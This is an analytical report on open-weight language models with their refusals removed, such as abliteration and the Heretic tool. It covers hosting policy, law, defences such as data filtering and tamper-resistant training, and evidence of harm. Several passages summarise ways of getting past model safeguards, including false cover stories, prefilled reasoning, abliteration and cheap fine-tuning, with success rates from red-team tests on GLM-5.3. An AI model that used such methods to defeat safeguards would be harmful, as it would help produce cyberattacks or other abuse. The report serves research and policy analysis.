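Hobbyists don't respect ownership consistently. They openly built on Miqu without a licence, while the accusers treated a breach of Heretic's licence as a serious offence. One difference is that Mensch had signalled some tolerance and Weidmann had not. Another is that Miqu's modifiers admitted where it came from, whereas HauhauCS allegedly concealed the program's origin. Hobbyists seem to get angrier when someone hides a source than when someone uses it without permission.

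### What cards tell users about risk

Producers generally disclose that they have removed refusals, and researchers rely on these disclosures to find modified models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* searched model names and descriptions because testing every model was impractical. The study estimated that each of 700,000 models would take ten minutes to install, so installation alone would take one machine more than 13 years. But this kind of search can't show how many producers don't disclose the change.

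Modifiers are much less consistent in disclosing who should use a model and what could go wrong. HauhauCS's two Qwen3.6 cards have no risk statement. On the card for the 27-billion-weight model, HauhauCS mentions automated and manual tests for refusals, and asks users to report obstructive refusals so that a later version can fix them. The introduction that Heretic generates has no field for risks or intended users.

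Other producers do warn users. Eric Hartford wrote on the cards for his early uncensored models that the models had no guardrails and that users were responsible for what they did with them, as they would be with a knife or a car. huihui-ai, the most prolific producer in 10a Labs' data, has used a longer standard warning that its models are unsuitable for children and public-facing products. The warning also recommends the models for research and controlled settings and disclaims responsibility for the consequences.

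These examples show the range of approaches but not how common each one is. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* noted in 2025 that there was little evidence on how people alter and redistribute such models. General disclaimers like these also protect the producer more than the user. A card would be more informative if it listed what the maker hadn't tested, such as long conversations, medical questions or replies to someone in distress.

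### Whether to publish the research

The researchers who announced the refusal direction on LessWrong in 2024 defended publishing it by arguing that people could already remove refusals cheaply. That argument doesn't settle whether researchers with such a finding should warn developers first.

The standard way of doing this in computer security is called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw tells the software's vendor privately and allows time for a repair, often 90 days, before publishing the details. The vendor sends out an update, and publication gives users a reason to install it. The delay is useful because most people end up better protected.

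That bargain doesn't work for models that people have already downloaded, because anyone who wants a model without refusals won't install an update. No fix was known in 2024 either, and in Young's comparison more than two years later, newer releases were still not consistently harder to abliterate. A 90-day delay would probably have held hobbyists back for about that long and left existing models just as vulnerable.

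Privately warning developers could still help with models they haven't released yet. A developer could test whether its safeguards survive the technique and, if they don't, postpone publishing the weights of a dangerous model. For this to work, the researchers would have to know which developers were about to release such a model, and those developers would have to act on the warning.

Publication also has defensive benefits. Labunets' work on why some refusals are easier to remove builds directly on the 2024 finding and could lead to sturdier training. Grant Engberson, of the consultancy Rearc, similarly argues that tools like Heretic reveal how brittle models' safeguards were, rather than making safe models dangerous. His company used the method to build a tool for detecting vulnerabilities.

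His argument is more convincing for the original research than for Heretic. By the time Heretic appeared, researchers had known for more than a year that refusals were brittle. Heretic made this easier to demonstrate, but it also let many more people act on it. Researchers can limit that second effect to some extent by publishing a finding without a ready-made program. For abliteration, withholding the program might not have gained much time, because the idea is simple enough that a competent programmer could have written the code from the paper.

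## What can platforms, developers and law do about modified models?

Hugging Face has no general ban on models modified to remove refusals. It can restrict or delete individual models, but copies often remain elsewhere. Developers have more control before they publish a model, because they can leave dangerous material out of the training data. Most existing legal duties apply to companies that train large models or run services, and very few apply to hobbyists who upload edited copies.

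### Hugging Face's policy and labels

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits material designed to damage computer systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and anything that attempts to generate malicious code. ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms, keeps an extract with this wording, titled *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. Uploaders must also reduce the risk that people use their models to produce child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. The copy captured in August 2026 was still dated 10 April 2025, several months before Heretic appeared.

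Much depends on the word "designed". Someone who removes a model's refusals so that it will write horror fiction also makes it more likely to write malware, but hasn't designed it for that. A strict reading of the clause on malicious code could cover such a model, but it would also cover many ordinary models with weak safety training. GitHub, which hosts the tools for removing refusals, is more explicit about software with both good and bad uses. It allows such material for security research, assumes good intentions, and restricts access only in rare cases of very widespread abuse.

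In June 2023, Hugging Face rewrote its policy and made consent the central value. *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) applies consent to what users see and to how models represent people's identities. Consent is a good test for a model that imitates a real person, but it is much less helpful for an uncensored language model, because there is usually no identifiable person the maker could have asked.

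The "Not-For-All-Audiences" label follows from the same idea. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, also from 2023, describes it as a tag on the model card that protects visitors from violent or sexual content they didn't ask to see. Visitors to a labelled page see a warning they can click through. Owners can add the tag themselves, and other people can propose it. In the discussion *Add not-for-all-audiences tag*, davanstrien, a member of Hugging Face's staff, proposed it to a repository's owner.

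*Consiglieres in the Shadow* found the label on 1,916 (16.52%) of the 11,598 models it identified as uncensored. This figure mostly shows how many owners added the label or accepted somebody's suggestion to add it. The paper treats the labelled models as ones that Hugging Face had flagged for breaking its policy, and concludes that moderation is weak, but the label doesn't mean that anyone has found a breach. The 11,598 models also include ordinary base models that never had safety training. A model that never refuses requests might not need the label if its maker intends it for programming.

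Gated access is a stronger restriction. Users must accept conditions and share their contact details before they can download the files, and the repository's owner can choose to approve each person individually. When users report a model, Hugging Face can ask the owner to gate it or make it private, and can also make it less visible or disable it. Gating discourages casual visitors and leaves a record of who downloaded the model, but anyone who is given access can upload an ungated copy.

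It is unclear how actively Hugging Face looks for violations. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* describes the company as acting only on users' reports. In Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, a company spokesperson said the team is always working to identify content that breaks its guidelines, including content that people report.

### The GLM-5.3 removal and the Nvidia deal

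In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged it to be strong at cyberattacks and poorly safeguarded. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai acknowledged it couldn't control what people did to the model after release.

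Modified versions of GLM-5.3 soon appeared on Hugging Face. In early October, the company took down one whose name advertised it as abliterated for offensive cyber work. When Stokel-Walker looked in November, the same producer still had another abliterated version on the site, with gated access, and other producers were offering models explicitly for offensive security. The makers of one said they had tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

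The removal fits a policy based on what a model is designed for, since the model's name made its purpose clear. But a producer can easily get around a policy that relies on names by uploading the same weights under a blander one. The producer would lose only the publicity, which may matter a little because users find these models by searching for words like those in the original name.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that distributing the results on a mass scale without restriction was different. Andrew Arditi, whose research led to abliteration, said he felt "a bit torn" about whether platforms should allow the models.

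Hugging Face has a practical reason to value models that refuse less. In July 2026, an autonomous AI system broke into its computers. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) recounts how staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, which meant submitting large amounts of real attack data, and the attempt failed. They used GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, instead. Boudier concludes that defenders should have an open model ready on their own machines. That is a good argument for hosting open-weight models, but a weaker one for hosting versions with every refusal removed, since GLM-5.2 was an ordinary release.

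Hugging Face will probably soon have a new owner. On 3 September 2026, Nvidia announced a deal to buy it for $12.93 billion (Taha, 2026, *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal*). The price includes about $11.9 billion for the company and $1 billion to retain employees, and the deal is expected to close in the first half of 2027 (The Energy Mag, *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face*). Nvidia promised to keep the platform open to models from every developer and to any make of hardware, but made no commitment about uncensored models. Because Nvidia depends on government export licences, it may be more sensitive to political complaints than Hugging Face has been, but there is no evidence that the sale influenced the October removal.

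### Does removing an account remove its models?

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* argues that deleting a producer's repository does little to reduce a model's availability, because other accounts have usually repackaged the model by then. Copies may also be in the library of Ollama, a popular program for running models at home. Three redistributors made 52% of the copies, so 10a Labs suggests that changes affecting a few such accounts would make more difference than action against producers.

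The paper's example is Triangle104, an account that had published 936 copies and later disappeared from Hugging Face along with all of them. 10a Labs writes that the models remain available as copies elsewhere. This is plausible, because Triangle104 repackaged other people's public models and the originals didn't depend on it. But the example doesn't test the claim about producers, since Triangle104 was a redistributor. The paper also doesn't establish whether Hugging Face removed the account or its owner closed it, and 10a Labs didn't measure how many of the 936 models are still available.

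Redistributors also copy some producers' models far more than others'. Many obscure models probably have no copies, so they could disappear from public view if their makers' accounts closed. Most copies that do exist are quantised, and hobbyists seldom build on quantised models. Removing an original could therefore slow further modification, even though many people could still run the model.

Replacing a large redistributor would not be technically difficult. Quantising a model requires no training, and the software is free. A 4-bit file for a model with 8 billion weights takes up about 5 gigabytes. If all 3,471 originals were that size, storing one file for each would take about 17 terabytes, which would fit on a single large hard drive. The larger models would need considerably more space, but a determined volunteer could afford to store the most popular models several times over.

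Reputation and convenience would take longer to rebuild, because mradermacher's users know where to ask for a conversion and trust the files they get. If the account closed, other people would probably replace the popular models within days, while obscure ones might take months or never return. This is a guess, since nobody has published measurements of what happened after a redistributor of language models disappeared.

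Ollama's library may be a more important bottleneck than any one account. 10a Labs found 1,643 software projects on GitHub that used or recommended uncensored models. Of their introductory pages, 43% mentioned Ollama and 14% mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face. Eric Hartford's Dolphin models powered 30% of the projects, which 10a Labs attributes mainly to their place in Ollama's library, where a developer can install one with a single command. The number of new projects began rising in mid-2025, before Heretic increased the supply of models. These findings suggest that developers pick what is easiest to install, so removing a model from a convenient library could reduce casual use even if the files remained available elsewhere.

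### What happened when Civitai deleted models

Civitai, a hub for image models, is the best comparison because it has removed models on a much larger scale. In spring 2025, under pressure from payment companies uneasy about sexual content, it tightened its rules and then banned models that imitate real people. Even so, its card processor stopped serving it that May.

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people after the rule change, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich, had kept a list of the deleted models, and a reporter used it to find about 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. Transformer later found that prolific uploaders of such models still had their accounts, including one who mentioned a project to archive Civitai.

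A few volunteers can therefore put thousands of models back online. But those 5,000 are only about a tenth of what Civitai deleted, so the ban made most of the models harder to find on the mainstream sites. People who knew about the specialist archive described earlier could still get many of them. Full language models would probably be harder to restore, because they take up many gigabytes, while most of the deleted files were small adapters.

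The payment companies had power over Civitai because it sold services to its users. They have almost none over a hobbyist who uploads files for free, and Hugging Face earns much of its money from businesses that have no interest in uncensored models. Moderation of image tools on Hugging Face also remains patchy. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, describes tests in which seven of nine leading image tools on the site undressed a woman in response to a plain request.

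Some toolmakers have prepared for stricter rules on language models. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann told NPR in May 2026, in a report carried by WYSU, that he was working to keep his program, Heretic, available if platforms began removing abliterated models. Banning the models would not remove the program, which people could use to recreate them from the originals.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

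Removing refusals only gives access to what a model already knows, so a developer can protect a model by making sure it never learns the most dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, they first filtered out documents about biological threats. They used a list of key terms to find suspicious documents and a small language model to choose which of those to discard. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing power needed for training.

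The filtered models did poorly on questions about biological threats but as well as the unfiltered ones on other subjects. When the researchers tried to teach them the missing material, the filtering held up through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about biological threats, more than ten times as long as earlier defences had lasted. But 300 million tokens is only about one part in 1,800 of the original training text. The result shows that relearning is expensive for a hobbyist, but a well-funded group might still manage it.

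Filtering has other limits. A filtered model could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt, so a model that can search the web might find what it wasn't taught. Larger models may also be able to infer some of what the filter removed. Filtering suits narrow subjects such as making pathogens more dangerous. It is much harder to apply to hacking, because finding a flaw to exploit takes nearly the same knowledge as finding one to fix. Developers also have to filter before training, so filtering does nothing about models that people have already downloaded.

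OpenAI filtered some material about chemical and biological weapons out of the training data for its gpt-oss models. Before releasing the models in August 2025, its researchers also trained a version to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. That version still did worse than o3, a commercial model that OpenAI had judged to be below its high-risk threshold. This kind of test assesses the risks of an open release more realistically than counting refusals, but its value is limited by how hard the testers try, and hobbyists' methods keep improving.

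### Training that resists tampering

Other researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove from a finished model. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) proposed TAR in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates someone fine-tuning the safeguards away, then adjusts the weights to make the attempt less likely to work. The researchers reported that the safeguards survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning.

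Later tests were less encouraging. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi, Wei and colleagues found that small changes to the attack could defeat TAR and another defence. In some cases, repeating the attack with a different random starting point was enough. In 2025, Che, Casper and colleagues tested methods meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, and could undo the leading ones within 16 steps of fine-tuning.

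These defences tend to fail because a developer trains the model to withstand a particular set of attacks, and an attacker can choose a different one. Many defences also suppress knowledge without erasing it, so a little further training can bring it back. Filtering the training data lasts longer because the model never learns the filtered material.

Abliteration is a narrower threat, and developers may be able to resist it more easily. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025), Abu Shairah and colleagues trained models to explain their refusals at length instead of giving a short stock apology. Abliteration then lowered refusal rates by at most 10 percentage points, compared with 70 to 80 points for ordinary versions of the same models. This fits the evidence that short, uniform refusals are easier to remove. But the models were small (at most 7 billion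 weights), and someone blocked by the defence could try fine-tuning instead.

There is little sign yet that any of this has made released models more resistant to modification. In Young's comparison, newer releases were not consistently harder to abliterate than older ones.

### Companies that sell access to modified models

People can use a modified model without downloading it. Abliteration, a startup in Palo Alto, began selling access to an edited version of GLM-5.3 on 31 August 2026, within weeks of the original's release. The company promotes its products as AI that "doesn't say no", according to Wright's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (2026). It runs the model itself and does not publish the modified weights, according to Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026). Customers therefore don't need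 the expensive hardware that a model of this size requires.

On its website, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, Abliteration.ai presents its customers as security testers, content moderation teams, researchers and defence contractors, and offers them tools to set their own limits and audit how their staff use the model. Its co-founder, Devon, told SC Media that defenders need to imitate attackers so that they can move quickly (*Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*). The service itself won't write sexual material about children or text about self-harm, according to a Taiwanese report, Sun Media's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026).

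Venice.ai, which commissioned an uncensored model from Hartford, also sells one made with Heretic. 10a Labs found 77 projects on GitHub that used Venice.ai's service or the commissioned model, including at least one imitation of WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals.

A company is easier to hold to account than an anonymous uploader because it has an address, a bank account and servers. It can also refuse a customer or cooperate with the police. But it can only give investigators the information it records, and Abliteration advertises that it keeps no customer data by default. That protects a security team working with confidential material, but it would also make misuse harder to trace.

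The original developers' licences could give them some control over such businesses. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found that at least 25.5% of the open uncensored models behind the commercial applications it examined were being used in breach of their licences. A developer could sue, but would first have to find out which model a service was running, and would have no claim if the licence allowed all uses.

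### The EU's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, such as documenting it, respecting copyright and summarising its training data. Treating everyone who modifies a model as a provider would have extended these duties to thousands of hobbyists. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a modifier becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. The new provider's duties then cover only the modification.

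Llama 3.1 8B shows how far hobbyists are from this threshold. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per weight per token. Meta trained this model's 8 billion weights on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion, or about 7.2 × 10^23 operations. The table compares this total with two of the modifications described earlier, assuming the hardware ran at its maximum speed throughout.

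| Work | Operations | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3 times as much |
| One-third threshold | 2.4 × 10^23 | Equal |
| Fine-tuning for 26 hours on four data-centre processors | At most 1.2 × 10^20 | About 1/2,000 |
| A 45-minute run of Heretic on a gaming graphics card | At most 4 × 10^17 | About 1/600,000 |

Merging and quantising involve no training, so they add essentially no training compute. If a modifier can't find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, the guidelines use a fixed threshold of a third of 10^23 operations for an ordinary general-purpose model. Both modifications in the table would fall far below that too. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would currently meet its test.

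The amount of computation used to modify a model is a reasonable measure of how much the modifier has added, but a poor measure of how much they have changed the model's safety. Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve this, because removing refusals takes less computation than most harmless fine-tuning. A threshold low enough to cover modifications made with Heretic would also cover fine-tuning a model to learn Dutch.

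The Act instead puts most of the responsibility on the original developer. Providers of the most capable models, presumed to be those trained with more than 10^25 operations, must assess and reduce serious risks. The Act's preamble lists the possible removal of guardrails among the things to consider. Developers therefore can't assume that a model's refusals will still work after release, but the duty doesn't apply to the person who removes them.

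### Rules in the United States, Britain and China

In September 2026, the United States had no federal requirement for developers to build particular safeguards into their models, according to Sun Media. The Trump administration had agreed a voluntary framework in August for checking major developers' new models before release, but it did not cover open-source models. Udinmwen's *In a twist of irony, a Chinese open source GLM-5.2 AI model* reported that officials were also debating restrictions on open-weight models that month. Members of the House had watched a demonstration of abliterated models in April. One of them, Andy Ogles, described the software as available on "kind of the black market", although anyone can download it openly from Hugging Face and GitHub.

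California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, targets developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations. The federal Take It Down Act, passed in 2025, makes it a crime to publish sexual images of real people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It also requires platforms to remove these images within 48 hours of a valid request, but it does not apply to the models that produce them.

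In 2025, the British government proposed a criminal offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI model optimised to produce images of child sexual abuse. Because such a rule is based on a model's purpose, it can apply to a hobbyist's small adapter however little computing power it took to make. A similar rule is harder to write for language models with their refusals removed, because a novelist, a security tester and a criminal may all use the same file.

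China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in the country. Anyone who runs a modified model as a public chatbot there has to prevent it from producing illegal content. The rules exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public, and they were not written with hobbyists in mind. It is less clear whether they cover someone who only uploads modified weights, particularly if the people who download them live abroad.

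## What harm has been traced to modified models?

Modified models readily answer harmful requests, and the most capable ones can help with serious cyberattacks. The evidence that criminals use them is less complete, and few public accounts connect a modified language model to a particular victim. Much of the disagreement is about how much more someone can do with a model that doesn't refuse than with an ordinary one.

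### Willingness to comply

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj put 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. On average, the modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. DeepSeek's R1 model drafted the requests and Sokhansanj edited them. He avoided well-known test sets in case the modified models' producers had used them when removing refusals. All but three requests were direct questions, with no attempt to trick the model.

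Sokhansanj used GPT-5 to judge whether each reply complied with the request. He labelled 300 replies himself, and GPT-5's labels matched his in 99.7% of cases. Llama 3.3's matched in only 68.3%, so a less accurate judge could have changed the result considerably. He counted partial answers as compliance, and the score doesn't measure whether an answer would have worked.

This test defined "unsafe" broadly. Some requests concerned Chinese rules on social stability and the labelling of deepfakes, and even unmodified models often complied with those. Requests for harmful instructions, such as help with phishing, are more relevant to crime. Unmodified models complied with almost none of these, while modified models complied with more than three-quarters. Compliance increased least for requests for biased content.

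The comparison group had only five unmodified models, and it did not include the originals of all 20 modified ones. One of the five, a DeepSeek model, complied with 39% of requests, while the other four averaged about 14%. Larger modified models were not consistently more compliant than smaller ones.

Sokhansanj also concludes that modifiers don't have to sacrifice capability. His evidence is that only about 3% of the modified models' replies were errors or nonsense, but a fluent reply can still be wrong. DreamFast's comparison of Gemma variants found that some edits did serious damage and others very little.

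### What a willing model can do

In 2025 the evidence on dangerous abilities was fairly reassuring, since even the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI had deliberately made dangerous fell short of the company's high-risk threshold. GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai released in late August 2026, is much better at hacking. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, found that it could build complete exploits (working attacks on software flaws) on its own. Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview five months earlier because that model had the same ability.

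Several organisations have tested GLM-5.3. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the detailed results from Anthropic and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's own figures in August, and AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) covers tests by the security company Irregular.

| Tester | Task | GLM-5.3 | Comparison model |
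|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ExploitBench: complete exploits for known browser flaws | 50 of 410 attempts (12%) | 56 of 410 (14%), Mythos Preview |
| Anthropic | Taking full control of open-source programs | 4% | 6%, Mythos Preview |
| CAISI | ExploitBench, with partial credit | 61.1% | 100%, best US score |
| CAISI | ExploitGym | 9.4% | 44.4%, best US score |
| Z.ai | ExploitBench | 54.4% | 78.0%, Mythos 5 |
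| Z.ai | CyberGym: finding and confirming flaws | 84.5% | 83.8%, Mythos 5 |
| Irregular | Multi-stage attack simulations | 3 of 13, at least once | Not given |

The ExploitBench scores differ so much partly because the testers counted differently. Anthropic counted only complete exploits and scored every attempt, while CAISI took the best of three attempts. Chance could easily explain the gap between 50 and 56 successes, so GLM-5.3 was about level with Mythos Preview on that test, but it was clearly behind newer American models at turning flaws into attacks. CAISI put it about four months behind the best US models overall.

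Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger. But CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet released, and Irregular recorded its best result for an openly available model, so the main finding doesn't depend on Anthropic.

Anthropic also tested the model on more realistic work. According to Vonk, one researcher had the model work on a copy of a popular browser for a day, giving it less than an hour of attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. A smaller version of GLM-5.3 turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack in eight hours, a run that would have cost about $20 at Z.ai's prices.

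GLM-5.3 refuses direct requests to attack a critical system. Anthropic tested ways around this in simulated attacks, running each method 50 times. A false cover story got the model to cooperate 64% of the time. Writing the start of its reasoning for it raised this to 92%, and abliteration to 100%. The same cover story failed on Claude. Anthropic spent about $4,400 on abliteration and estimated that an experienced team could do it for $1,200. The abliterated model refused 2% to 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from more than 90%, and did as well as before on science questions.

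These results say little about the far smaller models that most hobbyists modify.

### Signs of criminal use

Researchers study the software that people build on modified models and what criminals write about those models, because nobody can monitor what people ask a model at home.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* examined 1,643 projects on GitHub that used or recommended an uncensored model. It classed 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious and the other 1,232 as ambiguous, meaning they could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. No person checked this automatic sorting or the study's model counts.

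These labels are hard to interpret. None of them meant harmless, even though 16% of the projects were for processing documents. The malicious group covered hacking, fraud and malware, but also any content that specifically exploited the lack of safeguards. Even if all 257 cybersecurity tools and all nine malware generators were in that group, at least 145 of its 411 projects must have been something else, such as chatbots.

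A project page is also a poor guide to intent. Someone may describe a toy as a tool for crime to attract attention, and a professional criminal has little reason to publish tools. The 1,643 projects had about 11,600 stars, or roughly seven each, so most probably had few users. But some reach people who would never visit GitHub, since 110 mention Telegram, where anyone can chat with a model through a bot.

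*Consiglieres in the Shadow* looked for uncensored models in services that were already running. Of 188 AI applications taken from seven online directories, 52 used such models. The study found another 229 applications on GitHub and 32 listings about uncensored models on three underground forums. According to the listings, forum members mainly wanted the models for erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. Experienced members taught newcomers to build cheap substitutes for the chatbots that criminals sell, and shared scripts for doing so.

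Two of the four activities the study counts as cybercriminal are sexual role-play and sexual storytelling, which are often legal between adults. Its definition of "uncensored" also includes ordinary base models. The 52 applications therefore can't be counted as 52 criminal operations. Some findings are still serious, since the researchers report that part of the role-play content involved the sexual abuse of children.

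Other evidence is anecdotal. NPR's report, carried by WYSU, describes a message that the Counter Extremism Project found in a pro-ISIS chat room. The sender claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives for an attack on a building in the United States. On a cybercrime forum, someone who wanted to use AI for scam calls asked how to get round a model's guardrails, and another user recommended Heretic. These messages show interest, but they don't establish that anyone carried out an attack or a fraud.

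### Documented harm

Neither 10a Labs nor NPR describes a prosecution or a confirmed attack in which a modified language model was identified as playing a part. According to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), Nathan Lambert, author of the newsletter Interconnects, wrote on 6 October 2026 that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the GLM-5.3 model more than a month after its weights came out. He took this as a reason to doubt calls for banning open models.

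10a Labs studied repositories, not court files or police reports, so cases may exist even though its paper reports none. A month is also a short time to discover a cyberattack, investigate it and publish the findings. Attackers seldom say which model they used, and a victim who finds malicious code usually can't tell from the code which model produced it.

Some better-known cases involve ordinary chatbots. NPR reports that people have used popular chatbots with guardrails to plan mass violence and to make deepfake images of child sexual abuse, and that some parents accuse chatbots of encouraging their children to harm themselves. These cases don't show that ordinary chatbots are more dangerous than modified models, because ordinary chatbots have vastly more users and their companies may have records that investigators can obtain.

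The harm is much clearer with image models. When someone uses a modified image model to make a sexual picture of a real person, the picture itself is the harm, and the communities described earlier exist to make such pictures. Sokhansanj left image generators out of his study partly because they are harder to track, since people routinely alter them and run them at home.

### How much risk does refusal removal add?

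Defenders of refusal removal can fairly say that it adds no knowledge to a model and that the original models are often easy to trick. If a cover story works on GLM-5.3 64% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who tries three times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Sometimes no trick is needed. CAISI found that the safeguards of the previous model, GLM-5.2, allowed it to help develop exploits.

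Capable criminals could also remove refusals themselves. Sokhansanj cites a team that stripped most of the safety training from a model with 70 billion weights for less than $200 in 2024. Another group needed only 100 examples and about an hour on a consumer graphics card to make Llama 2 answer nearly everything it had refused. Even the $4,400 that Anthropic spent on GLM-5.3 would be a small expense for a successful ransomware gang.

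But many people who might do harm are not capable criminals. The would-be scammer on the forum had to ask how to get round a guardrail, as did the newcomers whom experienced members were teaching. A ready-made modified model removes that obstacle for them, and Vonk reports that modified copies of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release. Sokhansanj's test is relevant to such users because most of his requests were direct, and someone who asks once and gives up will get much further with a modified model.

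Small models may matter more than their own abilities suggest. According to Sokhansanj, one research team showed that an uncensored model could write basic malware for a more capable, guarded model to improve. The uncensored model only had to do the part that the guarded one would refuse.

No company can monitor an open-weight model that runs offline, whether or not it has been modified. Critics also cite this as a danger of modified models, but it is an argument against releasing the weights more than against removing refusals afterwards. The argument is weaker for the largest models, because someone who rents data-centre hardware has to deal with a company that may keep payment records.

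The risk also depends on how good the base models are. When open-weight models contained little information about hacking, removing their refusals mostly produced poor answers. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight model trailed the leading closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. Removing refusals adds no knowledge to a model, but it gives users access to more as open-weight models improve.

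Refusal removal may also change how a model responds to its user. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at the counterterrorism centre NCITE, told NPR that some abliterated models respond to talk of building a bomb with cheerful encouragement. He worried about the effect on someone with no other social contact. This concern applies even if the information was already available, because a search engine doesn't encourage the user to act on it.

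### Defenders' uses

A model that refuses to discuss malware is little help to security teams, who need to study attacks. Noam Schwartz, head of the AI security company Alice, told NPR that models without guardrails are useful for cybersecurity research and for catching criminals. Hunter said that police might use one to simulate terrorist attacks. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can benefit defenders.

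Leading companies accept that some defenders need fewer restrictions. Baptista and Chen describe Mythos as a version of Claude Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations. Trusted defenders had already used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. The dispute is therefore mainly about who should have such a model. Vetting lets defenders start before attackers do, but it can exclude independent researchers and small companies. A publicly released modified model is equally available to them and to criminals.

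### What evidence would decide

An experiment could measure how much risk removing refusals adds. Researchers could recruit people without specialist training and set them a safe but realistic task, such as breaking into a network built for the purpose. Each participant would be randomly assigned a search engine, an original open-weight model or the same model with its refusals removed. Those with the original model could try any trick to get past its refusals. If they did nearly as well as those with the modified model, removing refusals would add little for that task. If many of them gave up after a few refusals, the refusals would be a real obstacle.

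Another group could get the original model and instructions for removing the refusals themselves. Comparing their results with those of people given a finished copy would show how much difference ready-made models make. The researchers would also need to repeat the experiment with experienced hackers, because the answer may be quite different for them.

Police records could provide evidence about people who actually intend harm, which an experiment can't. Investigators who find a language model on a suspect's computer could record which model it was, whether anyone had removed its refusals, and whether the suspect had tried an ordinary chatbot first. A series of cases in which chatbots refused to help and modified models then helped people commit crimes would be strong evidence of added risk. If most offenders had got what they wanted from ordinary models, the case for concentrating on refusal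 removal would be much weaker.

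## Can one forecast when a capability will reach hobbyists?

Forecasters can estimate to within a few months when an open-weight model will match today's best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. They can also be fairly confident that someone will publish a version with its refusals removed within days of the model's release. It is much harder to forecast when such a model will run on home computers, how many people will modify it and how many will use the modified versions.

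These questions are easy to confuse because three different things spread among hobbyists. A method, such as abliteration, spreads as text and code, and people can apply it to many models. A modified copy exists only after someone applies a method to a particular model. A level of capability, such as the ability to write working attacks on software, spreads when a developer trains a model that has it and publishes the weights.

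Removing refusals became easier when Heretic became popular in November 2025, and the number of modified copies jumped, but this made no model better at hacking. Hobbyists gained a far more capable model in August 2026, when Z.ai published GLM-5.3. By then abliteration, a technique for removing refusals, was already two years old.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The simplest way to measure this lag is to find the closed model that an open one matches and count the time between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* does this for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that test,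 GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it.

AISI's headline estimate of 4 to 7 months therefore combines two tests with different results and isn't a margin of error around one figure. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations of that kind.

CAISI also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 on hacking, but to an older model on overall ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found a shorter lag using a public index of general ability.

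| Tester | What the test covered | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
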